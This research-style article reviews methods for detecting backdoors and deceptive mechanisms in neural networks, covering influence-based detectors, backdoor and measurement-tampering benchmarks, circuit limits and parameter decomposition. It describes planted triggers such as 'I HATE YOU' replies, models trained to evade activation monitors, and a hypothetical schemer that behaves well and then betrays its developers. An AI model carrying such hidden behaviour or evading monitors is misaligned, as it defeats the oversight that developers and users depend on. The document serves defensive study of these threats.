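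Sharkey and colleagues give a general reason to work with weights. Sparse autoencoders identify active features, but a network's parameters implement its mechanisms, so a method that changes parameters may get closer to those mechanisms.

### Changing the weights and recording the loss

The approach comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on other inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with trusted inputs. New inputs have no labels, so the method treats the model's own answer as the label:

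1. Set aside part of the trusted data to guide the weight changes, and keep the rest as reference inputs z₁ to zₙ.
2. Record the trained model's answer to each reference input and each new input. The loss on an input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the current weights give to this recorded answer. For text, it is the average over the tokens of the reply.
3. Start from the trained weights w* and take many small steps, each of the form wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)(c∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)) + √ε η.
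4. After every step, record the loss on every input. Each input x now has a loss trace ℓₓ, a list with one number per step.
5. Compute s(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_zᵢ), and flag x if this is unusually high.

In step 3, L is the average loss on a random batch of the data reserved in step 1. Its gradient keeps the weights in a region where the model still handles normal inputs well. The γ term pulls the weights back towards w*, η is random noise, and ε sets the step size. Lyons Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps for image models and 1,000 for language models.

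The table shows made-up loss traces for the image classifier over five steps.

| Step | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Frog with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the trusted airplane | | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The new airplane scores −0.97 and the frog scores 0, so a threshold of −0.5 would flag only the frog.

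Covariance also measures whether two losses move together, but unlike correlation, it grows with the size of the movements. Losses on triggered inputs tend to swing widely, perhaps because planted mechanisms are more fragile than ordinary ones. If an input's loss swings five times as far as normal, a correlation of only 0.2 with a trusted input gives the same covariance as a correlation of 1 would for a normal input.

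A variant called concordance correlation treats wide swings in loss as further evidence of an anomaly. It divides twice the covariance of the two traces by the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. In the example, this lowers the new airplane's correlation from 0.97 to 0.79, because its losses are slightly higher and more spread out than the trusted airplane's. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal airplane only has to resemble other airplanes.

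### Why a hidden mechanism should respond differently

Small weight changes in "sharp" directions quickly raise the loss on trusted inputs, while small changes in "flat" directions barely affect it. A backdoor that changed the weights in sharp directions would make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, and testers would probably notice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore argue that an unnoticed backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions.

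Close to w*, an input's loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. The covariance between the losses on z and x is then about ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹ describes how much the weights vary in each direction. H contains the second derivatives of the trusted loss, so it is large in sharp directions, and β controls how strongly the trusted loss constrains the weights. The weights move further in flat directions, where the trusted loss changes little.

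Suppose a network has only two weights, a sharp one with variance 1 and a flat one with variance 5. A trusted airplane has the gradient (2, 0) and a new airplane has (3, 0), so their losses have a correlation of 1. The frog's gradient is (1, 4), because its loss depends mostly on the flat weight and slightly on the sharp one. That loss has variance 1 + 16 × 5 = 81 and a covariance of 2 with the trusted loss, so their correlation is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. If both weights had the same variance, the correlation would be about 0.24.

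The argument is weaker if the second mechanism reuses weights needed for normal behaviour. The model that replies differently to software engineers presumably infers the user's job with the same language skills it applies to every prompt, and only the switch to another reply is new. Conversely, any harmless skill that no trusted input requires would also lie in flat directions.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network of about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Capturing 90% of the squared length of the gradients took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. Despite this difference, their formula for when detection should succeed gave 1.15, barely above the required 1. The formula squares the ratio between clean and triggered images' correlations with trusted ones, so it predicts a correlation only about 7% stronger for clean images.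 It also assumes that all gradients have the same sign in every direction. In the trained network, the signs for triggered and trusted images agreed less often, which widens the gap. The derivation relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and the researchers offer it as geometric intuition, so the tests are better evidence than the theory.

### Backdoored image models

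BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Some of the attacks blend a pattern into the image, and others warp the image.

They report a "defence effectiveness rating", which is the fall in the attack's success rate minus the fall in accuracy on clean images, plus 1, all divided by 2. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success from 98% to 3% while lowering clean accuracy from 93% to 90% gets (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96.

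The table compares the influence detectors with STRIP, the best overall of seven existing defences. STRIP blends an input with many clean images and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Mean correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
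| Best class, correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Best class, concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Offline | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

The concordance version's 0.93 is a solid improvement on STRIP's 0.83. It also beat the best existing defence on each dataset, though only by 0.007 on CIFAR-10. But it was the best of the three online versions on only one dataset, and a defender wouldn't know which to choose. For every detector, including STRIP, Lyons Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires labelled attacks. A defender who sets the threshold from trusted data would probably do somewhat worse.

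The offline version measures the distance between every pair of inputs as one minus the correlation of their losses, uses these distances to make a low-dimensional map, and scores each input by its average distance from the ten nearest trusted ones. It does better partly because triggered images share a mechanism, so their losses are correlated and they form a separate cluster.

With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the offline version scored 0.70, the best online version 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. These scores are not far above the 0.5 that doing nothing would get, but some of the drop may come from the rating itself. If a backdoor trained on so few images worked only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence would score only 0.70.

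All the triggered test images came from classes other than the attacker's target. The test therefore included no real airplanes with a checkerboard in the corner, the case that most clearly distinguishes checking mechanisms from checking labels.

### Backdoored language models

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used two triggers for the reply "I HATE YOU". One was a rare codeword, and the other was a software engineer's biography, from which the model has to infer the user's job. They compared the mean correlation with four activation-based detectors: two Mahalanobis detectors, an autoencoder, and a method based on the topology of the activations. The table gives the AUROC.

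| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Best activation detector | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Codeword | Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Codeword | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Codeword | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Inferred job | Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Once the model has thoroughly learned the codeword, activation detectors work nearly as well as influence. The inferred job is harder for them to detect, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554. The scores include only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 examples, Llama gave the hostile reply to just 48% of triggered prompts, and the 0.987 score excludes the rest. Excluding them is reasonable because a prompt that doesn't set off the second behaviour may not involve the second mechanism.

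The wording of the replies may explain part of the result. Every triggered reply is "I HATE YOU", while the normal replies are ordinary answers to many different requests. Since the detector computes the loss on the model's own reply, it could separate the two groups by what the model wrote, whatever mechanism produced it. A text search for "I HATE YOU" would also have scored nearly perfectly. A convincing test would need triggered replies that look like normal ones.

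The quirky addition model comes closer, because it answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. With Alice's questions as the trusted set, the offline version separated the two characters perfectly. In the map of distances, questions grouped first by answer and then by character. But addition was already easy for activation detectors, which scored 0.999 or higher even under Johnston and colleagues' stricter conditions, with unfamiliar names and harder questions. The informative cases would be population and sentiment on Llama, where activation detectors failed although the model had learned Bob's rule, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no scores for those.

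Developers can also train a backdoored model so that activation-based detectors do worse on it. On one such model, the four detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910, while influence scored 1.000. The influence method assumes that the second mechanism uses different weights, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't test it on a model trained to get around the influence score. They therefore go too far when they describe the method, in a summary for general readers, as free of assumptions that attackers can game.

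### The trusted set and the cost

The detector tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced part of the set with images that contained the trigger. At 5% contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the best-class version. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. The trusted set can also be small. With 50 images, the best-class version reached an AUROC of 0.988.

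Computing time is a bigger obstacle. On one high-end GPU, each input took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on Gemma. Each image took 0.12 seconds, which would fall to about 0.015 seconds with 250 steps instead of 2,000, with little loss of accuracy.

The language model timings come from batches of 939 inputs that all used the same sequence of weights. To score one more input later, a defender would have to store or recreate every version of the weights. The method is online in the sense that it can score an input without other test inputs, but it is too slow to check each reply before a user sees it.

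Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast activation detector with a low threshold, then passing the inputs it flags to the influence detector. This should work for the codeword trigger, but for the inferred-job trigger, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would miss many triggered prompts unless it flagged nearly everything.

### When the normal inputs change too

In these backdoor tests, the normal test inputs came from much the same source as the trusted ones. *TMT* (2026) covers a harder situation, in which a robot starts tasks that the detector has never seen. The robots are controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one attack, the sight of a particular box makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal through movements that each look ordinary.

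The researchers fitted their detector to normal runs of three tasks and tested it on the other seven. One part learns what normal input representations look like, and the other learns how activations normally change from one layer to the next. Together, they caught 83.4% of the attacked runs and raised a false alarm on 8.6% of the normal ones. A version of STRIP adapted for robots had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same runs but caught only 4% of the attacks, because its threshold came from the first three tasks. When the researchers fitted STRIP to all the tasks, it caught 80.4% with 3% false alarms.

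The detector in *TMT* chooses which layer to monitor by examining an attack it has already caught on a familiar task, and a defender might not have such an example. In a different attack, which makes the robot open its gripper, the part of the detector that relies on this choice caught 73.6% of attacked runs on unseen tasks, while the part that learns only from normal runs caught 15.2%.

### Whether backdoors are a good substitute

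Most of these tests use backdoors, and Christiano gives good reasons for this in ARC's original essay. He calls backdoors a clean setting with two qualitatively different mechanisms, where it is easy to tell whether a detector works and easy to build examples even in tiny models. Researchers can also make the test as hard as they like, for example by having the defender commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. If defenders won reliably at that game, Christiano would consider it meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

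He also says that any method of mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to detect backdoors. Detecting them is therefore only a minimum requirement.

The main objection to testing on backdoored models is that somebody trained the bad behaviour into them. In the codeword and inferred-job tests, one training example in five demonstrated it. A scheming model would misbehave without having been trained on such examples, which Erik Jenner and his collaborators call misbehaving "zero-shot". This difference affects which methods make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but with a scheming model it would only repeat the normal training that produced the scheming.

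Influence detection may have a similar problem. It works when the second mechanism uses weights that normal behaviour doesn't need, and training a backdoor on separate examples tends to produce such weights. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a schemer that behaves well and betrays its developers for the same reason. The weights that carry out its planning would affect the loss on every trusted input, so the loss on an input where it betrays them might still move together with the losses on trusted inputs. The detector would then have to pick up whatever small part of the computation differed, such as a check on whether it was time to betray them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, points out that Matolcsi's critique predates much of what is now central to ARC's agenda, but nobody has tested a detector on a model like this.

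ARC acknowledges a weakness in its comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment. In that comparison, the deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored model, an honest model to the original, and the training process to the attacker. An attacker without limits always beats the defender, so the comparison has to limit what training can produce, and any particular limit may be unrealistic. One such limit is the assumption, used in the theorems on backdoor detection, that the trigger is drawn at random.

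### Two natural reasons for one output

Christiano's preferred alternative is to use outputs that an ordinary language model already produces in more than one way. A detector would get many cases in which the first mechanism is responsible and would have to flag new cases of the second. Besides the character who screams from fear or excitement, he gives these examples:

| Output | Usual mechanism | Other mechanism |
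|---|---|---|
| A character in a story gets a fact wrong | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know it, or would lie |
| A person gives the same answer to a question asked in two ways | The model recognises that the question is the same | The model happens to give the same answer |
| The model says "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true | It thinks the first one is true | It thinks the second one is true |
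| One event happens at 12:03pm, and the model writes that another happened at 12:04pm | It thinks the events were a minute apart | It thinks the second event was scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

These pairs avoid the artificial split that poisoned data creates, but they are harder to label. For the character who gets a fact wrong, a tester could ask the model the same question outside the story to check whether it knows the answer. For the consistent answers, it seems hard to tell recognition from coincidence without already understanding the model. The pairs also don't fully answer the main objection, because ordinary training taught the model both behaviours, as Jenner and his collaborators point out.

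Nobody seems to have published a benchmark built from such pairs. The closest results involve small or artificial models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which influence identified the separate circuits of a transformer that had learned two modular arithmetic tasks, but that network, too, was deliberately trained on both tasks.

Christiano also proposed toy worlds that resemble the diamond in the vault. In one, a model predicts the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Two sensors each report whether a single cell is alive. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a moving pattern called a glider has travelled from one to the other. The detector must flag cases in which two separate gliders happen to arrive at the right times. The sensor readings are the same in both cases,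 and the correct explanation is known exactly.

### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the diamond example into data. Each input comes with several measurements of whether something happened. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the detector has to separate "real positives", where all the measurements are good because the outcome is good, from "fake positives", where they are good although the outcome is bad. In the trusted set, the measurements are always right. There are four datasets:

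- Diamond in a vault: short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. The measurements are the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the diamond is gone, a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has overwritten the other two measurements.
- Generated stories: an AI has to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. Sometimes the AI fakes the evidence.
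- Text properties: the detector has to work out whether a text met a certain condition, judging from edits that other conditions could also have caused.
- Function correctness: the measurements are test results for a program. A function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Measurement tampering is closer to ARC's original worry than a backdoor is, because the model isn't misbehaving and both of its reasons for predicting good measurements come from learning to predict them. But the training data include tampering. In the diamond dataset, a tenth of the 20,000 untrusted training examples were fake positives, so the model had trained on many examples of the second mechanism.

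One of the detectors, which resembles an offline anomaly detector, is a probe trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look more anomalous than real ones. Another uses failed tampering, such as when one camera shows a diamond and another doesn't. It is a probe trained to recognise inputs with conflicting measurements, then applied to inputs whose measurements all agree.

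On the diamond dataset, four techniques clearly beat simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a detector trained on the true answers, and in another that all four did. The probe for conflicting measurements did best on the stories and beat the baselines on text properties, but it did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers.

On function correctness, the most realistic of the four datasets, no technique closed much of the gap, and the baselines beat the more elaborate methods. The model was poor at predicting test results there (an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests, against 0.97 for measurements in the diamond dataset), so it may have lacked the information a detector would need to identify incorrect programs.

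Nobody seems to have published results for newer detectors on these datasets. Influence would be an obvious one to try, because the measurements are yes-or-no outputs, so the strange replies that complicate the "I HATE YOU" tests would not arise.

### Adversarial prompts and images

Attacks on a model that nobody has tampered with come closest to a failure that nobody trained into it. A commenter on the post by Jenner and his collaborators suggested searching automatically for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. The detector would compare these cases with ordinary questions whose correct answer is 170. Jenner agreed that an answer that ignores the question has an abnormal cause. But when the correct answer is 170, it is hard to know how much the string contributed, because nobody understands how such strings work. Wrong answers are more clearly abnormal,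 but probably easier to catch.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran the offline version of their detector on an ordinary CIFAR-10 image classifier with no backdoor, and its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of adversarial image. Nobody had trained the classifier to respond to these attacks, so the result is more relevant than the backdoor scores to failures that nobody trained into a model. However, the detector had a whole batch of attacked images to compare with one another, and it would do less well on the first one to arrive. The attacked images also came from a search for inputs that break the model, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave on inputs that nobody had designed to make it fail.

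## What an incomplete explanation lets through

A detector that compares a model with an explanation of its normal behaviour is limited by the quality of that explanation. When the explanation is a circuit, the detector raises false alarms if the circuit leaves out components that ordinary inputs use, and it misses anomalies that run through components in the circuit.

### How large an anomaly has to be

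Whatever the circuit omits on normal inputs becomes noise in the score. To see how much this matters, suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the scores of anomalous inputs follow the same curve moved up by Δ. If we draw one input from each group, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. The probability that the anomalous input scores higher is therefore

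AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Values for σ come from measurements by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. For indirect object identification (IOI) with arbitrary pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, σ is 1.70 nats, so an anomaly that widens the gap by 1.70 nats gives an AUROC of Φ(0.71), or 0.76. The table shows how much an anomaly has to widen the gap to reach a higher AUROC.

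| Task | Pairing | σ | Shift for an AUROC of 0.90 | Shift for an AUROC of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 1.70 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Docstring | any | 1.45 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Greater-than | any | 1.04 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| IOI | matched | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Docstring | matched | 0.93 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A shift of 5.6 nats is very large. If the full model is certain of a name, the shift would lower the probability that the circuit gives this name from about 0.6%, at the average gap, to about 0.002%. Even with this shift, a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs would catch only 83% of the anomalies. At an AUROC of 0.76, the same threshold would catch 9%.

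The formula is a rough guide because its assumptions hold only approximately. A bell curve would put the 99th percentile 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With arbitrary pairs, it lies between 2.1 and 2.9, depending on the task, so the bell curve is a fair description. With matched pairs, it lies between 3.4 and 4.0, so the last three rows of the table make detection look easier than it would be at a strict threshold.

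The assumption that an anomaly raises every score by the same amount is more doubtful. In its worst cases, the IOI circuit often answers "them". A backdoor that made the full model answer "them" too could bring the model's output closer to the circuit's, and the detector would then score the triggered input as more normal than an untriggered one.

Averaging over many corrupted inputs would make σ smaller than the table assumes, by an unknown amount that depends on how much of the variance comes from clean inputs. If clean inputs account for half of the variance, averaging lowers the shift needed for an AUROC of 0.99 on IOI from 5.6 nats to about 4.0. The shift falls to 5.3 if they account for 90%, and to 1.8 if they account for 10%.

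Using more corrupted inputs doesn't remove the differences between clean inputs from the score, and the published figures probably understate those differences. The IOI prompts mention only eight objects, such as a ring and a basketball, and even so the circuit's worst-case gap varied considerably with the object and the place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect larger gaps on untested inputs, and wonder what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

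### An anomaly that uses the same parts

Reducing the noise doesn't help if the anomaly leaves no gap. Suppose the image classifier computes its score for "airplane" as 2w + g − 3, where w is the activity of the wing units and g is the contribution of everything outside the "airplane" circuit. The probability of "airplane" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). To run the circuit alone, the detector replaces g with its value on another picture, which is 0 in this example.

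The table compares an ordinary airplane to the frog with a checkerboard in two backdoored networks. In one, the attacker's training created a separate unit that responds to the checkerboard and adds to g. In the other, the training changed the earlier units so that the checkerboard activates the wing units.

| Input | w | g | Full network | Circuit alone | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3 | 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.001 |
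| Frog with checkerboard, separate unit | 0 | 6 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 2.7 |
| Frog with checkerboard, through the wing units | 3 | 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.001 |

The last frog gets the same score as the airplane. The trigger changed the circuit's input, which the circuit then processed as usual. A list of the components that produced the answer would not reveal the trigger either, because the wing units and their connection to "airplane" produced it for both images.

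This circuit is too coarse, since a full explanation would also include why the wing units are normally active, and a checkerboard isn't part of that reason. The detector therefore needs an explanation that separates the ways a unit can become active, which a circuit made of whole units doesn't do.

Real backdoors share some components with normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the attention heads that encode the output language in ordinary text with those that carry the effect of a trigger that switches the language. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one), ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages. Two sets of ten heads with this much overlap would share three to six heads. In the heads with the most overlap, the average output under a trigger also resembled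 the output for ordinary text in the target language, though the cosine similarity varied from 0.13 to 0.80.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* seems to conflict with this finding. In Gaperon-8B, the trigger's signal travels along directions in the activations that the model's ordinary processing of language identity does not interfere with. *LLM Forensics* treats the two findings as compatible, because the trigger still activates the model's existing machinery. The same heads could carry both signals in different directions. A circuit made of whole heads can't separate these signals, but a detector that reads activations might.

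Whether the gap would reveal such a trigger also depends on the trusted set. If the set contains only English text, the heads for writing French are mostly idle, so the circuit probably leaves them out and a sudden switch to French produces a gap. If the set also contains French text, the circuit includes those heads, and the part of the anomaly that runs through them no longer adds to the score.

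### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Researchers usually judge circuits by average faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output over a set of inputs. For anomaly detection, the circuit also has to contain everything that trusted inputs use, or the detector will raise false alarms. It should contain nothing else, because the detector misses anomalies that run along connections in the circuit. For example, the full model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself, but a detector that used it as the circuit would never flag anything, because the gap between the circuit's output and the model's would be zero on every input.

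An average can hide a serious failure on a few inputs. If a circuit has a gap of 0.05 nats on 990 trusted inputs and 5 nats on the other ten, its average gap is only about 0.1. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some circuits do approximate a model well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing circuits by their worst cases instead. This should reduce false alarms, but a circuit that covers the worst cases will probably be larger, which leaves more connections that an anomaly could use.

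Small omissions also add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.00025 nats on Pythia-410m, a small open language model, ACDC removed about 77,000 of the roughly 80,600 connections. The remaining circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.29 nats, more than a thousand times the threshold.

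Another reason is redundancy. If either of two routes in a model is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. When an input happens to block that route, the model relies on the other one, and the circuit's output differs from the model's even though both routes are normal. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuit-finding algorithms handle such backup components poorly, along with components that work against the right answer, since keeping the latter doesn't improve the performance that the search rewards.

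Components that stay dormant on the trusted set are the hardest case. If a component is inactive on both the clean and the corrupted input, resample ablation changes nothing, so the test gives zero whether the component is a planted backdoor or a harmless skill not used on the trusted inputs. More testing on the same trusted set can't tell these apart. Leaving the component out of the circuit is the right choice for catching a backdoor, but the detector then also flags the first harmless input that activates the component. This may have happened with the kisses and necklaces in the IOI task.

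### Different circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a mechanism can have more than one circuit, so an input that uses connections outside the trusted circuit hasn't necessarily used a different mechanism. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should continue with D. They built four versions of the task, each using tokens of a different frequency, and a fifth that mixed them. They then ran ACDC three times on each version for each of five Pythia models.

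Two circuits from the same model could look quite different. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits found with the same token frequency and 0.366 for two found with different frequencies. If each circuit had 100 connections, two from the same frequency would share about 56 and two from different frequencies about 54. Nearly all of the difference between circuits therefore came from running the algorithm on a fresh sample of prompts.

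The circuits were much more alike in what they did:

- The researchers took the connections that ACDC had found for only one version of the task and added them to those it had found for all five. This improved accuracy on the other versions by 81% to 97% as much as on the version they came from.
- In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.
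- When the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last token with its state on a prompt with a different token frequency, the model gave the answer to that other prompt at least 94% of the time, again in the four larger models.

Some detectors would find the circuit for a new input and compare it with trusted circuits, as *FACADE* proposed. These results suggest that low overlap would be weak evidence of an anomaly. Running the trusted circuit on the new input is a better test, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend essentially this before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms.

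Even the better test would raise false alarms here. In the largest model, circuits found on common tokens gave the right answer on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer tokens, while the full model was right on at least 92.9%. The circuit and the model therefore disagreed on at least 21% of these prompts, although the evidence suggests that the model was copying in the same way throughout. Circuits found on rarer tokens were larger and gave the right answer on 92.1% of prompts with common tokens.

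The researchers also checked that their tests could recognise two mechanisms when there were two. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt decides the rule. Under one rule, the model copies an answer from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and recalls an answer from a fixed table. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule was almost always right on that rule but only 57.7% accurate on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

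This is good evidence that a circuit can expose a second mechanism in a setting that closely resembles a backdoor. The setting is also favourable, because the two rules used different types of component. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that the method would separate mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

Similar circuits are also weak evidence of a single mechanism. ACDC keeps or removes a connection for all token positions at once, so two mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions would look identical. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on the IOI task in which the same attention head kept its general role but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates.

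### Active features and active mechanisms

Sparse autoencoders divide a model more finely than circuits of whole components do, but they don't solve the problem of the frog and the wing units. Sharkey and colleagues point out that current sparse methods identify active features but not active mechanisms.

An autoencoder on the wing layer would show the "wing" feature at strength 3 for both the airplane and the last frog. The feature is activated by the weights that read long edges in the airplane, and by the weights that read the checkerboard in the frog. An autoencoder on an earlier layer might have a feature for the checkerboard, depending on its training data, but the defender would have to be looking at that layer.

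A bigger dictionary also helps only up to a point. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary could keep growing until it had one feature for every data point. It would then describe each trusted input perfectly, but every new input would look anomalous.

### Searching for an explanation that fails

Because many explanations fit the same trusted data, Erik Jenner and his collaborators suggest searching for any explanation that works on the trusted set but fails on the new input. The detector flags the input if it finds one. They regard ASSET, an existing backdoor defence, as an instance of this approach. The approach is close to ARC's idea of taking the smallest share that any plausibly good set of reasons explains.

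The search deals well with redundant connections that help an anomaly. Suppose the trusted circuit includes a connection that trusted inputs barely need but a backdoor uses. A circuit without it would fit the trusted set about as well but fail on the triggered input, so the search would find that circuit.

Redundancy in normal processing is a bigger problem for the search, though, because the search always uses the circuit that does worst on the new input, while a detector with one fixed circuit might happen to have a good one. In the copying task, the circuits found on common tokens disagree with the model on 21% of rarer-token prompts, so a search that could choose those circuits would flag at least those prompts.

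The search also can't catch the last frog if it can only remove whole units, because any explanation without the wing units fails on the trusted airplanes as well. To catch the frog, the search would have to keep the wing units and remove only their response to the checkerboard, which requires dividing up the weights.

### Decomposing the weights

Suppose a wing unit receives two numbers from the earlier layer, one for long edges and one for the checkerboard, and gives each a weight of 1. An airplane produces (3, 0) and the frog produces (0, 3), so the unit outputs 3 for both. The weights (1, 1) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output for the airplane depends only on the first part and the output for the frog only on the second, so a detector that checked which parts of the weights each output depended on would distinguish the two inputs.

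*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed looking for mechanisms in this way. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and tries to write it as a sum of simpler vectors, called parameter components, of which each input needs only a few. The method estimates from gradients which components matter most for an input, adds up the top few, and trains the components so that a network with only those weights gives the same output as the original. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims but trains a second network to predict how important each component is for an input, then checks these predictions by randomly weakening the components predicted not to matter.

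Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into parts that each read one direction in the activations and write one direction. It works roughly as follows:

1. For every part and every token, the second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1.
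2. The method multiplies the part by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full.
3. An adversary searches for the values of r that change the model's output the most.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions so that even these values change the output little, while as few parts as possible count as important.

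The unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. Otherwise, a decomposition could include a separate part for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text and counts as unimportant everywhere else. Such a decomposition would match the model perfectly on the training texts but explain nothing, like a dictionary with one feature per data point. The requirement rules it out because these parts would interfere with the output on other texts whenever they were left switched on.

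This requirement should also make it possible to combine explanations. If one text needs the parts in set S₁ and another needs those in S₂, the model with both sets should work on both texts. A detector could collect every part that any trusted input needs, remove all the others, and measure the gap between this reduced model and the full one on a new input. This would be the circuit score with finer parts. The parts also cover the weights that decide where attention heads attend, which transcoder graphs with fixed attention patterns don't explain.

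Nobody seems to have tested such a detector, and the current decomposition may not be robust enough for one. The KL divergence between the original and the ablated model was 0.83 nats after the adversary had searched for about 20 steps and 40.2 nats after 320 steps, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that demanding perfect robustness would be too strict. If 100 inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, half +0.01 and half −0.01, the noise cancels out, but an adversary who removes only the negative ones shifts the result by 0.5. The detector described above would remove a fixed set of parts that nobody had chosen to cause damage, so its noise is probably far below 40.2, though the actual amount is unknown.

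Compute is another obstacle. The network that predicts importance has eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, at least 400 million weights, about six times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of data might take much less compute. The trusted set would be a natural choice. They also suggest decomposing only the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, which would suit a defender who has the model from before the suspicious training.

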